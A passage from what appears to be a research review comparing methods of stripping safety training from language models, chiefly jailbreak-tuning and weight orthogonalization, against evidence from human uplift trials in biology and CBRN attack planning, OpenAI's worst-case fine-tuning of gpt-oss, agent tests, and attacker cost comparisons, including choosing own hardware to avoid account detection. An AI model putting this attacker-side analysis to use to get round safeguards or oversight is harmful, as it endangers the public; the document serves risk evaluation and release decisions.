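| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

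The result in the first row is too imprecise to show that the models were useless. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

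Other measures favoured the group with models, which got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models as without, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but a modest one remains possible.

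The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, describes answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". According to Homeland Security News Wire, a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle.

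If jailbreak-tuning adds more mistakes to a model's answers than weight orthogonalization does, those mistakes would probably hinder novices like these the most. The trial didn't test this, because nobody in it used an altered model.

The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers, but switching off these filters doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model's weights. The trial measured how much the models helped with laboratory skills, not how much more they would have helped after an attack on their safety training.

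The trial's results may also be a poor guide to what a determined person could do. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, a trial co-author notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with a failed experiment. The co-author also stresses that the trial addressed only one threat, a novice attempting laboratory work, and that a trial with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

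### Written and computer-based tasks

Novices gain far more from models when the task is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with results from experts, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

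These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying it out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based work and laboratories, and recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but that small gain could matter more than a large gain for a novice.

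Even in on-screen tasks, people used only part of what the models could do. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory troubleshooting questions, Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and recent models working alone 55% to 61%. The novices may have used different models from those tested alone, but they seem to have lost about half of the available accuracy. Halloran reports smaller average losses from removing refusals, 13.4% for jailbreak-tuning and 2.2% for weight orthogonalization. How well a person uses a model could therefore matter more than which method removed its refusals.

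Refusals were also a minor obstacle in this trial. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. Removing safety training, by any method, can add little help on questions that a model already answers.

### Trials of attack planning

Other trials have asked people to write plans for an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report the largest in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They analysed 527 participants with limited knowledge of the relevant science. Some planned with an unreleased model, others planned with internet search, and one group planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised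 with the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met these conditions.

The quality of the model's instruction poorly predicted this result. Experts rated the instruction at least as good as an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A high score for harmful answers, such as a StrongREJECT score near 1, might also poorly predict what a person achieves.

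After the trial, the developer trained the model against the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filters. When the tests were repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This suggests that safeguards can reduce what people achieve with a model as well as what it outputs. The repeat tests don't separate the effect of the training, which an attacker might undo, from that of the filters, which changes to the weights wouldn't remove.

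Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial with two open-weight models, the company's own Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

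Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Most participants made no progress, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much the models help compared with the internet alone. Refusals may also explain part of the difference between the models. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Anyone who downloads the models can try to remove those refusals, so the relevant comparison for a malicious user would be between the two models with refusals removed.

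### What no trial has compared

The closest thing to a test of removing safety training is a 2024 Anthropic trial, which Gupta and colleagues list in their survey of earlier work. The trial divided 30 experts into three groups and used Claude 3 with its usual safety training as well as a helpful-only version. Anthropic found no significant uplift. Comparing these two versions can show how much refusals hinder users, but not whether one way of removing refusals leaves a more useful model than another.

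In one large trial, a jailbreak-tuned version of GPT-4o raised participants' belief in conspiracy theories. These participants were the people being persuaded, not malicious users seeking help, and none of them talked to an orthogonalized model.

A direct trial would have to be large. If 45% of people succeeded with an orthogonalized model and 35% with a jailbreak-tuned one, researchers would need about 375 people in each group, or 750 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly five times as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which cost $1.9 million according to METR. Detecting a smaller difference would require more people.

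All claims about which method helps malicious users more are therefore based on tests of models, with no direct evidence about what people can do with those models.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI attacked the larger one itself to estimate how dangerous it could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

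OpenAI first removed refusals by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with slight adjustments to the training, the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. This method differs from both jailbreak-tuning and weight orthogonalization, but it shows that further training can remove refusals without the damage Halloran found after jailbreak-tuning, at least with OpenAI's resources.

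The researchers then also tried to make the model more capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems from specialist datasets. The resulting model scored below a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it scored one point higher on that one. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3.

How much the training appears to help an attacker depends heavily on the baseline. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and after the training it scored above the level of human experts. But three other open-weight models scored about as well once the researchers had got past their refusals, so an attacker who could use one of those gained little from gpt-oss on these questions.

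OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the attacked versions didn't reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk or for cyber risk, which contributed to the decision to release the weights. The finding is specific to a 2025 model, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little and still produce very dangerous open-weight models over time. They didn't give the other open-weight models the same training, so those models' worst-case abilities may be higher than the comparison suggests.

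### Why a helpful-only model is an upper reference

Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only o3 as an approximate upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. A helpful-only model is also an approximate upper limit for jailbreak-tuning and weight orthogonalization, because its developer has the original training tools and can check that the model keeps its abilities. An outside attacker seeks the same result with fewer resources and may have to hide harmful examples in book text, attach a trigger or guess which internal direction controls refusal.

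A helpful-only model also gives both methods a common starting point:

ability after an attack = helpful-only ability × (1 − share lost)

Suppose a helpful-only model scores 70 on a test of dangerous ability. With the average losses from Halloran's study, it would score 60.6 after jailbreak-tuning and 68.5 after weight orthogonalization. Neither attack would produce a dangerous model if the developer set the limit at 75, and both would if the limit were 50. The choice of attack changes the result only if the limit lies between those two scores, so a developer can often judge a release without knowing which attack works better.

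Jailbreak prompts can fall much further short of the reference, as the 40% average loss in the agent experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests.

The reference isn't a strict upper limit, because an attacker with good data can teach a model new skills as well as remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute part of their biology model's improvement to added ability. A developer worried about well-funded attackers therefore also has to test what specialist training adds.

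### Agents that carry out tasks

Agents take many steps on their own, such as running commands and reading the results. Removing refusals helps only if the agent would otherwise refuse. In cyber tests by Wallace and colleagues, the original gpt-oss never refused, so there were no refusals for an attack to remove. After they trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

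Simulated computer networks were harder still, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed one without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, including poor use of time, trouble with tools and a tendency to ignore hints. Today's models are much better agents, but these kinds of failure are still relevant to comparing jailbreak-tuning with orthogonalization. In most of Halloran's models, jailbreak-tuning damaged the ability to follow instructions more than any other ability. If that damage carries over to agents, a jailbreak-tuned agent may comply with a harmful task but lose track of it, while an orthogonalized agent finishes it.

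Retrying can make up for some lost ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could tolerate that many failures when searching downloaded code for flaws. Lost reliability would matter more in an attack on a live system, where so many failures would attract attention.

AgentHarm, a benchmark published in 2024, is closer to the kind of test required for this comparison. It gives agents malicious tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task they complete, as well as whether they refuse. Halloran's study didn't include AgentHarm. Its nearest equivalent was the automated system for writing jailbreaks, in which orthogonalized models usually did better. That system organizes the work itself, so the model has less planning to do than an agent managing a task alone.

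### What attackers are known to have used

Known cases of misuse provide little evidence about jailbreak-tuning or other ways of removing safety training. Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign describes attackers who jailbroke Claude without changing its weights. So capable attackers may not need an altered model if they can jailbreak a hosted one.

Altered models are nevertheless easy to find. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Their examples include versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, two of the six models that Halloran altered. The publisher of the Qwen version describes it as "abliterated", which means orthogonalized.

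The publication of these models doesn't show that anyone has used them to cause harm. People also download them for fiction or security research, or because they dislike refusals. Still, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. A company can find misuse of its own service in its logs, but it gets no logs when someone runs a downloaded model. Public records will therefore contain more cases of jailbreaking hosted models than of altering open-weight ones, even if both are equally common.

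### When access matters more than the method

The wider access that jailbreak-tuning allows can outweigh the extra damage it does. Suppose a closed model with a fine-tuning service scores 80 on a test of ability and an open-weight model scores 65. The example uses Halloran's average losses, rounded.

| Model and method | Original score | Loss | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, jailbreak-tuning | 80 | 13% | 69.6 |
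| Open-weight model, weight orthogonalization | 65 | 2% | 63.7 |
| Open-weight model, jailbreak-tuning | 65 | 13% | 56.6 |

Weight orthogonalization is clearly better than jailbreak-tuning on the open-weight model. But the jailbreak-tuned closed model outperforms both versions of the open-weight model, because its initial lead in capability is larger than the extra capability that jailbreak-tuning removes. The attacker therefore does best with jailbreak-tuning, even though it usually does worse than weight orthogonalization when both are applied to the same model.

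With these losses, the orthogonalized model scores higher than the jailbreak-tuned closed model if its original score was more than 0.87 / 0.98, or about 89%, of the closed model's. In the example, its original score would have to be above 71. If jailbreak-tuning doesn't lower the closed model's score, as Murphy and colleagues' general-knowledge check suggests for three OpenAI models, the open-weight model's original score would need to be slightly higher than the closed model's.

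Closed models still lead overall, but on some biology tests the gap may be small enough to reverse the example's result. The highest score Hindustan Times reports for a model working alone on the Virology Capabilities Test is 61%, probably from a closed model. In tests by Reflection AI, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the text-only questions of a newer version of the test. That is 92% of the 61% score, just above the break-even point. The comparison is rough, because the two versions contain different questions and closed models have improved since. The gap may also differ between short questions and long agent tasks.

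Access to fine-tuning for closed models is also shrinking. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and nobody appears to have published a test of jailbreak-tuning on the reinforcement learning service that Google still offers. A strong closed model helps an attacker who relies on fine-tuning only if its developer sells a suitable form of it.

Even where such a service exists, the scores in the table don't reflect the risk that the company will notice the attack and close the account. An attacker who expects to be cut off before finishing a long task may get more use from a somewhat weaker model on their own hardware.
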